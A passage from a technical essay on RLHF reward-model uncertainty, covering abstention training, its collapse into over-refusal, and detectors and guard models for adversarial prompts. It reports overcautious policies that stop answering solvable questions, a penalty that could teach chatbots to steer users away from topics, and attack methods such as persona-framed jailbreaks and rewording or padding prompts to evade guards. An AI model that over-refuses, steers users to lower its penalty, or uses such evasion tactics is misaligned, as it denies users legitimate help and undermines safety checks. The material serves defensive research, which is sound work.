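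| Prompt | V_answer | V_decline | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Strange, declining is certain | 4 | 0.1 | 98 | 85 | 45 | 1.6 |
| Strange, declining is uncertain too | 4 | 4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

In the second row, the penalty works as intended. A developer could raise λ until the policy nearly always declines the strange prompt, without affecting the familiar one. In the third row, the reward model is as unsure about declining as about answering, so the policy answers 98% of the time whatever λ is. The uncertainty estimate for the answer is the same in both rows.

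The second row also shows that a penalty can reverse the ranking of two responses without changing the policy much. With λ = 0.5, the penalised reward is 0 for answering and 0.45 for declining, yet the policy still answers 85% of the time because the reference model gives answering a higher probability. Best-of-n sampling would select a response that declines here if the n samples included one.

### What the reward model and the policy must have seen

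For its scores for declining to have low variance, the reward model must be trained on comparisons from many kinds of prompt, including some where declining was the better choice and some where it was the worse one. If the only refusals in the data are of dangerous requests, an ensemble's members may disagree about how to score a refusal of a garbled request.

The mean reward for declining also affects how often the policy declines. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that RLHF can treat abstaining as unhelpful. This resembles the shared bias against hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found. If such a bias lowered the mean reward for declining by two points in the example above, the policy would answer the strange prompt 86% of the time with λ = 1, instead of 45%.

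A model trained to decline on one dataset can also decline too often on another. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions from supplied documents. They made an unanswerable version of each training question by replacing the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, and rewarded the model for refusing it. Across four datasets, correct refusals rose from 63% to 90% on average. The share of answerable questions that the model wrongly refused rose only from 7.5% to 8.8% on new questions from the training dataset, but from 9% to 55% on StrategyQA, which was not in the training data and often requires unstated reasoning steps. The refusal behaviour generalised poorly from one dataset even though the rewards came partly from known answers and so gave a reliable signal about when to refuse.

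The policy must also sample some responses that decline during training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) models one training step as multiplying each response's probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, which changes the balance among responses the policy already gives but adds no new ones. If a policy declines 10% of the time, a group of eight samples has a 57% chance of including at least one response that declines. If it declines once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group in 1,000 includes one, so training rarely has one to reinforce. Such a rare response would remain rare even at the exact optimum. With λ = 2, the policy in the second row would answer about 95% of the time instead of 1.6%.

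A developer can teach the policy to decline before reinforcement learning begins. *Abstain-R1* (2026) first fine-tunes a model on worked examples of declining to guess and then asking a clarifying question or saying what information is missing. Telling a model about the stakes may not be enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, researchers told recent models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. Abstention rates stayed close to zero even when the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

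Another option is to add an "abstain" action with its own reward, as Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do in *Knowing When to Quit*. The reference model gives this action zero probability, which would make the usual KL penalty undefined, so they calculate the penalty only over ordinary text.

### Dropping prompts and steering around them

The cancellation argument depends on the developer keeping every prompt at full weight. Dropping uncertain prompts from training does change the policy, because the same network responds to every prompt and an unreliable score on one can affect its responses to others.

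Giving uncertain prompts less weight is a milder option. Multiplying the reward by a weight w while leaving the KL penalty alone is equivalent to raising β to β/w. With w = 0.1, the policy in the worked example would answer 91% of the time, close to the reference model's 90%. If w also multiplies the KL penalty, the optimum for that prompt doesn't change. The weight then matters only because real training stops short of the optimum and because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. In either case, the policy learns less from unreliable scores but does not learn to decline.

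*RESTRAIN* (2025) weights each prompt so that the model gets smaller updates where its own responses are inconsistent. It calculates the weights once, from a frozen copy of the model, so they don't rise as the model becomes more confident during training. UARM, from Pan and colleagues, has a similar effect but relies on the reward model's uncertainty.

The other exception occurs when the policy influences its later inputs. A chatbot's question affects the user's next message, and an agent's search query determines which pages it reads. A penalty on the first prompt still cancels, but penalties on later inputs do not, because they depend on what the policy did. Suppose an agent can move to a familiar state with u = 0.1 or an unfamiliar one with u = 4, and the two are otherwise equally attractive. With β = λ = 1, the optimal policy chooses the familiar state about 49 times as often.

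In these settings, only a narrower class of reward changes is harmless. *2D-DPO* (2024) gives the condition that each step's reward may change only by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any function of the state. The changes along a path then add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so they don't favour one route over another with the same endpoints. An uncertainty penalty instead accumulates with each uncertain state the agent passes through, which gives the agent a reason to ask for clarification early. The penalty could also teach a chatbot to steer users away from unusual topics, which would reduce the penalty without making any answer more reliable.

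### Inverse reward design and the need for a reference point

An agent that moves through an environment can avoid states that its designers never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with a simulated robot on a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer wrote a reward that favoured short routes and penalised grass, but forgot that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that followed the reward literally could drive straight through the lava.

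Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b · V)

Here V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and b measures how good the designer is at this task. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over possible true rewards. The training map contained no lava, so a true reward that penalised lava explained the designer's choice just as well as one that ignored it. The value of lava therefore stayed uncertain, like the value of code in the earlier example of a Bayesian linear head.

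The robot sampled possible rewards from this distribution and chose the route with the best worst case, which led it around the lava. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. It mostly avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

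The robot could take another route because the map contained one. A language model answering a single prompt cannot avoid that prompt, so declining has to be its safe option.

Having a safe route is still not enough, because risk aversion depends on where each possible reward function puts its zero. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible:

| | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Worst case |
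|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Action B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A, measured relative to B | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| B, measured relative to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious agent chooses A on the original scores and B on the relative ones, even though each reward function gives the same difference between the actions in both cases. An agent that maximised the average would choose A either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that "rewards need a reference point", and tried three. When the robot's starting position is set to zero under every reward function, the robot tends to stay put if it is very uncertain. When the reference point is the average features of its behaviour in training, it tends to imitate that behaviour. The third reference point adjusts for the total reward available on the map. The training average worked best, which they attributed to the test maps being similar to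 the training map.

They also found it safer to calculate the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. This seems to conflict with the argument behind AdvPO that taking separate worst cases is needlessly cautious. They explain that they had sampled only a limited number of possible rewards, none of which was likely to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

For a language model, a standard refusal is a natural reference point. The developer would subtract each ensemble member's score for the refusal from its scores for the other responses, which would fix the refusal's reward and variance at zero. This would help to interpret the third row of the worked example, where answering and declining both have a variance of 4. If each member's two scores are too high or too low by the same amount, the difference between them has no variance, and the policy should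 answer. If the two scores vary independently, the difference has a variance of 8, and with λ = 0.5 the policy would answer 42% of the time instead of 98%.

The drawback is that all the uncertainty then counts against answering. If the ensemble members all score an answer highly but differ on how low to score a refusal, the penalty still pushes the policy towards refusing.

### What happens when declining earns a fixed reward

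Many recent methods give the policy a fixed reward for saying that it is unsure, instead of having the reward model score refusals. Zeng, Huang and colleagues tested this approach in *UCPO* (January 2026). The policy's responses express its own uncertainty, not the reward model's, and known answers determine whether the other responses are right or wrong. The results therefore show how a policy learns to decline, but not whether reward-model uncertainty can be used to teach it when to decline.

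They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value r_u for an expression of uncertainty. Subtracting the group's mean makes the advantage of an uncertain response positive only if

(right answers)/(right answers + wrong answers) < r_u

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an uncertain response earns r_u = 0.5. In a group with five right answers, two wrong ones and one uncertain response, the mean reward is 0.69, so training discourages the uncertain response because its reward is below the mean. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two uncertain responses, the mean is 0.25, so training encourages the uncertain responses.

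This rule is sensible for any one prompt, but in practice the policy tended to learn a single behaviour for all prompts. Qwen3-8B, which could usually solve the mathematics problems it was given, expressed uncertainty close to 0% of the time. The problems were much harder for Llama 3.1 8B, and its rate reached 100% when it was trained with r_u at 0.5 or above. Its average F1 score, which penalises both wrong answers and unnecessary caution, fell from 19.1 before training to 9.0 with r_u = 0.5 and 4.3 with r_u = 0.8.

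*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) explains how this collapse can happen despite a KL penalty. Let p be the policy's probability of attempting an answer. The effect of the reward on the decision to answer and the pull of the KL penalty are both proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. If answering everything loses points on average and the prompts share parameters, training can push p down even for questions the model can answer. Once p is near zero, neither the reward nor the KL penalty does much to raise it. In the paper's live test, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

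GRPO can also distort the intended penalty for errors. If abstaining earns zero and only one response in a group of eight attempts an answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, even if the developer set the penalty for an error at 4.5 times the reward for a right answer.

The change from too little caution to too much can be abrupt. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model could either answer a mathematics problem, losing points if it was wrong, or say "I don't know" for zero points. With penalties below a critical level, it abstained on 1% to 3% of held-out problems, compared with 2% before training. At four times that level, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. With a penalty 25% above the critical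 level, it was more selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had previously solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest.

UCPO, the remedy from Zeng and colleagues, calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without counting uncertain responses. An uncertain response then receives γ times the advantage of a right answer, where

γ = P_w/(P_u + P_w) · (1 − P_u) − P_r/(P_r + P_w) · P_u

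P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in the group. When a group has one right, six wrong and one uncertain response, γ is about 0.73, so training encourages uncertain responses. When it has one right, one wrong and six uncertain responses, γ is about −0.34, which discourages a policy from always declining.

On mathematics, UCPO raised the share of Llama's attempted answers that were right from 19.1% to 28.5%, and raised its F1 score to 22.7. On general knowledge, UCPO got a higher share of attempted answers right than ordinary GRPO (58.6% compared with 49.3%), but its F1 score was lower (43.1 compared with 49.3). UCPO also discards any group of attempts that does not contain both a right and a wrong answer, including those for prompts on which every attempt fails, where learning to decline would be most useful.

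Other researchers also vary the reward for declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases it on the estimated difficulty of each question and adjusts it when the policy starts to collapse. *TIAR* (2026) starts with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 50%. It then changes the reward for abstaining to 1 when every attempt at the question fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. The threshold is still 50%, but the incentives to abstain below it and to answer above it are stronger.

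### Training the policy or adding a gate

Instead of training the policy to abstain, a developer can let it answer and use a separate gate to decide whether the user sees the result. Error rates alone don't give a fair comparison of the two approaches, because a model can easily have a low error rate if it answers very few questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the gate's threshold to match the share of questions answered by each policy trained to abstain.

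They tested three models on three sets of factual questions. The gate was a small classifier that estimated from the model's internal state whether its answer was right. They applied it to the original model and to a version trained only to answer accurately. The trained alternatives were R-Tuning, which uses supervised examples of admitting uncertainty, TruthRL, which uses the 1, 0, −1 reward, and UCPO. The table gives the average error rate among answered questions.

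| Trained method | Its own error rate | Gate on the original model | Gate after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

TruthRL did better than a gate on the original model, but mainly because training had improved its answers. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got about 84% wrong. A gate based on agreement among several sampled answers did about as well, at 85%. After accuracy training, the gate had a small average lead over TruthRL, but this came entirely from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B.

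The gate's clearer advantage is that developers can change its threshold after training to control how often the system answers. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Adding a gate to a policy that already abstains gives only partial control, because the gate can withhold more answers but cannot recover those the policy declined to give.

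A gate can also act before or during an answer. Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, at each point in a solution, the chance that the final answer would be correct, and stopped the attempt when that chance fell below a threshold. Phi-3, a small language model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the gate stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

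However, a gate can fail on unfamiliar questions, where a developer most needs it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a gate for Qwen3-14B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. On new questions from the same set, the gate let the model answer 30.9% with an error rate of 14.5%, while a simpler confidence filter let it answer 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the gate scored worse than declining everything would have. Training the policy itself to abstain brought no consistent gain, but those runs used only 504 questions.

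None of these gates used a reward model's uncertainty. A gate that did would avoid several of the problems with training, because it could withhold an answer even if the policy never samples a refusal and the reward model has never scored one. It could also use the prompt's own uncertainty, u(x), which has no effect as a penalty in single-turn training. But the developer would have to choose a threshold and keep the reward model running after release.

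## Whether uncertainty flags adversarial prompts

A gate that withholds answers when the reward model is uncertain about a prompt can stop an attack only if the attack raises that uncertainty. Some attacks probably do. One well-known kind adds near-random characters to a harmful request, and preference data contain little such text. But an attacker can also write in plain, polite English, and then the reward model's uncertainty may be no higher than usual.

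### Four properties that can come apart

Four descriptions of a prompt are easy to confuse:

- An unusual prompt is unlike the prompts in the reward model's training data.
- An uncertain prompt is one for which the reward model has too little relevant data to score the responses reliably.
- An adversarial prompt is one that its author wrote to make the policy behave badly.
- A harmful prompt is one to which a full and helpful answer would do damage.

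Whether a prompt is unusual or uncertain depends on the reward model and its data. Whether it is adversarial depends on its author's purpose, and whether it is harmful depends on what an answer would do. The table gives examples, and its uncertainty entries are guesses about a typical reward model.

| Prompt | Unusual | Uncertain | Adversarial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple sum, written out in Latin | Yes | No | No | No |
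| A request for a birthday poem, where the candidate poems differ in a way that no training comparison covered | No | Yes | No | No |
| "I'm sure 7 × 8 is 54, please confirm", from someone trying to get a false answer | No | No | Yes | No |
| A parent's sincere question about how much adult cold medicine will make a baby sleep through a flight | No | No | No | Yes |
| A request for bomb-making instructions, followed by random-looking characters | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
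| A fluent request for help with faking a video, from a supposed forensics expert | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

A reward model scores a prompt and response together, so its uncertainty depends on both, as the birthday poem example shows. The false sum example shows how an attack can succeed without any uncertainty. Fein and colleagues found that reward models often preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested. If all the members of an ensemble shared that preference, they would agree on the wrong score.

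The fake video request comes from *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues), a system in which one language model writes attacks on another by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. The supposed expert claims to be preparing a courtroom demonstration of the risks of AI-generated evidence, and asks for tools and detailed steps for copying a person's speech and facial movements. The wording is ordinary, and a real forensics expert could send the same prompt for an honest reason, so no detector that reads only the text could distinguish the attack from the honest request.

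### When the policy and the reward model fail together

Liang and colleagues used adversarial prompts to attack a policy and its reward model at the same time. The policy was a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, and the reward model had 4 billion. An attacking model wrote each prompt, along with a harmful response and a safe one. A judge model rated the policy's own answer for harm, and the reward model scored the responses.

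This exposed several kinds of failure. Sometimes the policy stayed safe, but the reward model scored the attacker's harmful response highly. Sometimes the policy gave a harmful answer and the reward model correctly scored it low, in which case more training or best-of-n sampling could help. In the worst cases, the policy gave a harmful answer and the reward model scored it highly. Further training would reinforce that answer, and a filter based on the score would let it through.

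Such joint failures are probably more common than they would be if the two models failed independently, because training teaches the policy whatever the reward model rewards. The attacks exposed a failure of some kind 63.5% of the time, but Liang and colleagues do not report joint failures separately in their main results.

An uncertainty estimate would be most valuable in a joint failure, because the score gives no warning. It would help only if the members of an ensemble did not all make the same error. They might well do so if the preference data contained no harmful requests with a professional excuse, since every member could then score the exchange as a thorough answer to a polite question. Liang and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, so their results do not show how often this happens.

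Liang and colleagues repaired the system by labelling the failures and training on them, first the reward model and then the policy. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95%. It reached 86% when they trained only the policy and kept the original reward model. The two runs also differed in their training data, but the gap suggests that errors in the reward model limited what policy training could fix. A second round of attacks on the repaired system exposed failures in 4.3% of attempts. The attacker was the same kind of system that had supplied the training examples. Liang and colleagues say their method is not designed for attacks that use strings of strange characters.

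### What a reward model registers about strange prompts

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model's output changes on unfamiliar prompts. They gave one reward model, small by current standards, English texts with pairs of summaries. They then translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

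To detect the change, they borrowed the energy score from research on image classifiers. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, it is

−log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Low rewards give a high energy, which is meant to indicate unfamiliar text. Detection was measured with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector 100%.

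| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy of the reward model | AUROC of the energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 63% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 73% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 77% |

The energy score detected translated responses better than translated prompts, but it was weak at both. For translated prompts, LeVine and colleagues report a false positive rate of about 71.5% at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95). They do not state in the main text which class counts as positive. If translated prompts are the positives, a filter that caught 95% of them would also flag 71.5% of English prompts. If English prompts are the positives, as is common in this field, a filter that let 95% of them through would also let through 71.5% of the translated ones. Either error rate would be too high for a useful filter.

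One reason may be that the reward model made little use of the prompt. When LeVine and colleagues replaced more and more of the prompt's words at random, the model's accuracy and confidence fell surprisingly little, even after every word had been replaced. A score that barely depends on the prompt is little help in detecting strange prompts.

Another weakness of the energy score is that it depends partly on the free constant C(x), which training leaves undetermined. Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy of about −2.3, while rewards of −1 and −2 give about 0.7, even though the pairs differ only in C(x). An ensemble with centred scores avoids some of this problem, but LeVine and colleagues did not test one.

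None of these prompts was an attack. A French news story is unfamiliar to a reward model trained on English summaries, but its author wasn't trying to fool a model. Bukharin and colleagues do work with adversarial text, but they use ensemble disagreement to detect unusual responses, not prompts.

### Distance from ordinary requests

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had already tried to detect harmful requests by their distance from ordinary ones. They had one set of conversations in which paid workers asked a model for help with everyday tasks, and another in which the workers tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery.

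The method records a language model's internal activations for each prompt as a list of numbers v. It then calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists for the helpful requests alone. A new prompt's score is

(v − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ) − (v − μ)ᵀD⁻¹(v − μ)

where D keeps only the diagonal of Σ. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which Miao and colleagues later used for responses. The second is the same distance calculated as if the coordinates were unrelated. Subtracting it leaves a score for unusual combinations.

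Suppose two coordinates measure formal vocabulary and sentence length, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt one unit above average on both coordinates has a score of about 1 − 2 = −1. A prompt one unit above average on formal vocabulary and one unit below on sentence length has a score of 20 − 2 = 18, because formal vocabulary rarely comes with short sentences in this data.

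With no harmful examples, the best layer of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, separated harmful requests from helpful ones with an AUROC of about 0.85. Bai and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the same activations, using all the helpful requests and ten harmful ones, which they duplicated to balance the classes. The AUROC rose to 0.94. With ten harmful examples, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached with none.

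The experiment separated two datasets that workers had written under different instructions, which is easier than separating harmful from harmless requests on the same subject. A historian's harmless question about bank robberies might also have been far from the everyday requests.

The result is also hard to apply to reward models. Bai and colleagues measured distance from the helpful data alone, but they also trained their reward model on attempts to provoke harm, as a developer who wants a safe assistant would, so that it scored polite refusals above harmful answers. That training reduces the model's uncertainty about such requests. In the earlier example of the Bayesian linear head, three relevant comparisons were enough to halve the uncertainty. A well-trained reward model should therefore have little uncertainty when it scores a refusal above a bomb recipe. Its uncertainty can then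 flag only the kinds of attack that its training missed, and the developer has to rely on the reward itself for the rest.

### Guard models and their confidence

Many developers screen prompts and responses with a separate guard model, usually a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Guard models learn from labelled examples rather than comparisons between responses, so they can classify a prompt before any response exists. They also output a probability that researchers can check against known labels, whereas a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Like a single reward model's predicted preference, this probability doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

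A guard model's confidence is still evidence about whether attacks look uncertain. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks. Several, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%. On a set of plainly harmful requests, this error ranged from 6.3% for WildGuard to 68.1% for the original Llama Guard, so Llama Guard confidently labelled many of them safe, and an uncertainty threshold would not have caught those mistakes.

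Liu and colleagues then tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some of these came from automated attacks that search for effective wording. Calibration was generally worse for the prompts than for the responses to them. WildGuard classified the prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. (The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many flagged prompts are harmful, and how many harmful prompts are flagged.)

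Those two numbers imply that WildGuard's calibration error on jailbreaks came mostly from underconfidence. An F1 score of 92.8% means it misclassified at most about 13% of the prompts. Overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong predictions, so at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from correct predictions made with too little confidence. The jailbreaks seem to have lowered the guard's confidence even though it was usually right. This gives some support to the idea that attacks look uncertain, but only for one guard and one set of attacks. It would help a gate only if ordinary prompts rarely lowered confidence in the same way.

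Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks. The table shows the average calibration error for five of those guards.

| Guard model | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.51% |
| WildGuard | 10.91% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.74% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 13.84% |

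Llama Guard 4 was less well calibrated than its predecessor. The calibration scores are averages over prompts and responses, with no separate scores for attacks, so they don't show whether the problem Liu and colleagues found on jailbreaks has improved.

A typical guard reads the text and predicts a one-word verdict. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods, s, gives the probability that the text is unsafe as σ(s). Every hidden word affects this result, so a single alarming phrase has less influence. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts a little at a time, typical guards' estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly 1 at one phrase. Several also did worse when the harmful part came early in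 a long prompt, which an attacker could exploit by adding harmless text after it.

A guard can be worse calibrated than another and still detect unsafe text better. Qwen3Guard had the worst calibration of the five but was slightly better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking unsafe text above safe text. A developer can often improve calibration after training with temperature scaling, which divides a guard's raw scores by a constant. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme but leaves the order of the prompts unchanged, so it can't make attacks easier to separate from ordinary requests.

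### Signals from the policy itself

Other detectors use signals from the policy as it reads a prompt or begins its answer. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain a language model is about the next word at each point in a prompt. They took the internal state partway through the network, applied the model's final output layer to it, and calculated the entropy of the resulting probabilities. Entropy is zero when one word is certain and largest when all words are equally likely.

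The overall level of uncertainty, measured as average entropy, was an unreliable signal. On one pair of datasets, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.89 for Qwen3, but only 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and 0.62 for Gemma. A better signal was how often entropy fell from one word to the next for Llama and Qwen3, or rose for Gemma. Across six pairs of datasets, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Llama and Qwen3 and 0.76 for Gemma.

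When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the average AUROC fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 for Gemma. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to score the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They took their harmful prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests and did not check whether any prompt got a harmful answer. They do not claim to measure epistemic uncertainty, since ambiguity and prompt length also affect entropy.

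The detector in *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) runs once the policy has started to answer. It uses the 50 most probable words or word fragments at each of the first ten steps to predict whether the full answer will be unsafe. For the training targets, a model finished each partial answer 16 times and a classifier judged the results. If four of the 16 endings are unsafe, the target is 25%. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because the same beginning can lead to different endings.

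ProbGuard was tested on Qwen3 with six kinds of attack on each of 200 harmful requests, or 1,200 attempts in all. Without a defence, about 46% of the attempts succeeded. With ProbGuard, nine succeeded (0.75%), compared with 29 (2.4%) for Llama Guard 3, the best alternative. Two classifiers that read the policy's hidden states let through 5.8% and 6.4%.

These success rates are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that stopped every answer would score 0%. Huang and colleagues do not report one for harmless prompts in their main results, and all their training prompts were harmful. On one Qwen3 test, a version given only the words the policy had chosen, without their probabilities, had a mean squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the full version and 0.115 for the best alternative method. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to predict the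 share of unsafe endings rather than from using the probabilities.

Neither the detector from Nikolenko and colleagues nor ProbGuard uses a reward model. The detector has the advantage of acting before the policy writes anything, but it needs access to internal states and is sensitive to phrasing. ProbGuard works with any model whose output probabilities are available. Its measure is also more relevant, because a prompt that the policy is about to refuse needs no gate, however strange or hostile it is.

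### An attacker who knows about the detector

Most of these tests used attacks that did not take the detector into account. Research on image classifiers shows that such tests can be misleading. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that if a good detector of such images exists, so does a classifier that is good at labelling them correctly.

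Suppose a detector labels an original image x correctly. For every altered image within a distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The following procedure then labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for any that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

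The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is at most ε from x, and the detector must therefore label it correctly.

The search would take far too long for the proof to provide a usable classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust just by using more computation on each image. A claim of excellent detection is therefore about as surprising as a claim of excellent classification at half the distance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75%, while the best classifier at half the distance reached 30%. The detectors appeared this strong mainly because most of the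 researchers had tested them only against fixed attacks, not against ones designed to evade them.

The theorem does not apply directly to prompts. It requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and it assumes that small changes to an input leave its correct label the same. The number of edited words is such a distance, but changing "kill a process" to "kill a person" takes one edit and makes a harmless request harmful. An attacker can also write an entirely new prompt instead of altering an old one. The lesson about testing still applies, because an attacker who knows that a gate uses reward-model uncertainty will look for a prompt that gets a harmful answer and keeps the uncertainty below the threshold.

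An attacker who can't calculate the uncertainty can still reword a prompt and try again. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and attempts are independent, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting past it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. Rewordings of one request are not independent, so these figures are probably too high, but a detector's catch rate for single prompts still overstates the protection against a persistent attacker.

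None of these studies directly tests a reward model's uncertainty on current adversarial prompts. LeVine and colleagues didn't test their reward model on attacks, and the work on guards and on the policy's own signals, which did use attacks or harmful requests, had no reward model. A direct test would use a reward-model ensemble, recent jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that match them in topic and style. For each prompt, it would measure how much the ensemble members disagree about the gap between the policy's answer and a refusal, because a gate also needs an alternative whose reward is certain. It would then report how many attacks the gate catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, and repeat the measurement with attackers who try to keep the disagreement low.

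### Rare attacks among ordinary prompts

The false-alarm rate matters so much because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, including 1,000 attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary prompts. The detector will catch 900 attacks and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged prompts will be attacks. For half the flagged prompts to be attacks, it would have to flag fewer than one ordinary prompt in 1,000 while still catching 90% of attacks.

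None of the AUROC values above is close to this. The next table uses a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, assuming that the scores of attacks and ordinary prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | Attacks caught out of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | about 30 | 9,990 | 0.3% |
| 0.85 | about 200 | 9,990 | 2% |
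| 0.94 | about 450 | 9,990 | 4% |
| 0.995 | about 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Under these assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 still misses more than half the attacks. Real scores may not follow normal distributions, so researchers should directly report the share of attacks caught at a low false-alarm rate.

The probability implied by a guard's score also depends on how rare unsafe prompts are. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a score of s = 3 gives a 95% chance that a prompt is unsafe. If only one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, the same score gives a chance of about 2%.

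A developer can reduce false alarms by sending flagged prompts to a second, more expensive check. If the second check also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary prompts, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, 810 attacks and about 100 ordinary prompts will remain flagged. Reward-model uncertainty could serve as one of the two checks even if it is too weak to use alone. But the two checks may well make the same errors, since a fluent prompt with a plausible excuse could get past both, and a harmless question about poisons could set off both.

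## The cost to helpfulness

A gate, or a policy trained to decline, over-refuses when it rejects a harmless request, which leaves an honest user without an answer. An uncertainty penalty can also make the answers that users do receive worse, by steering the policy away from better answers that have few similar examples in the reward model's training data. The second problem is harder to notice, because the user gets an acceptable answer and never sees the better one.

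### Good answers that caution rules out

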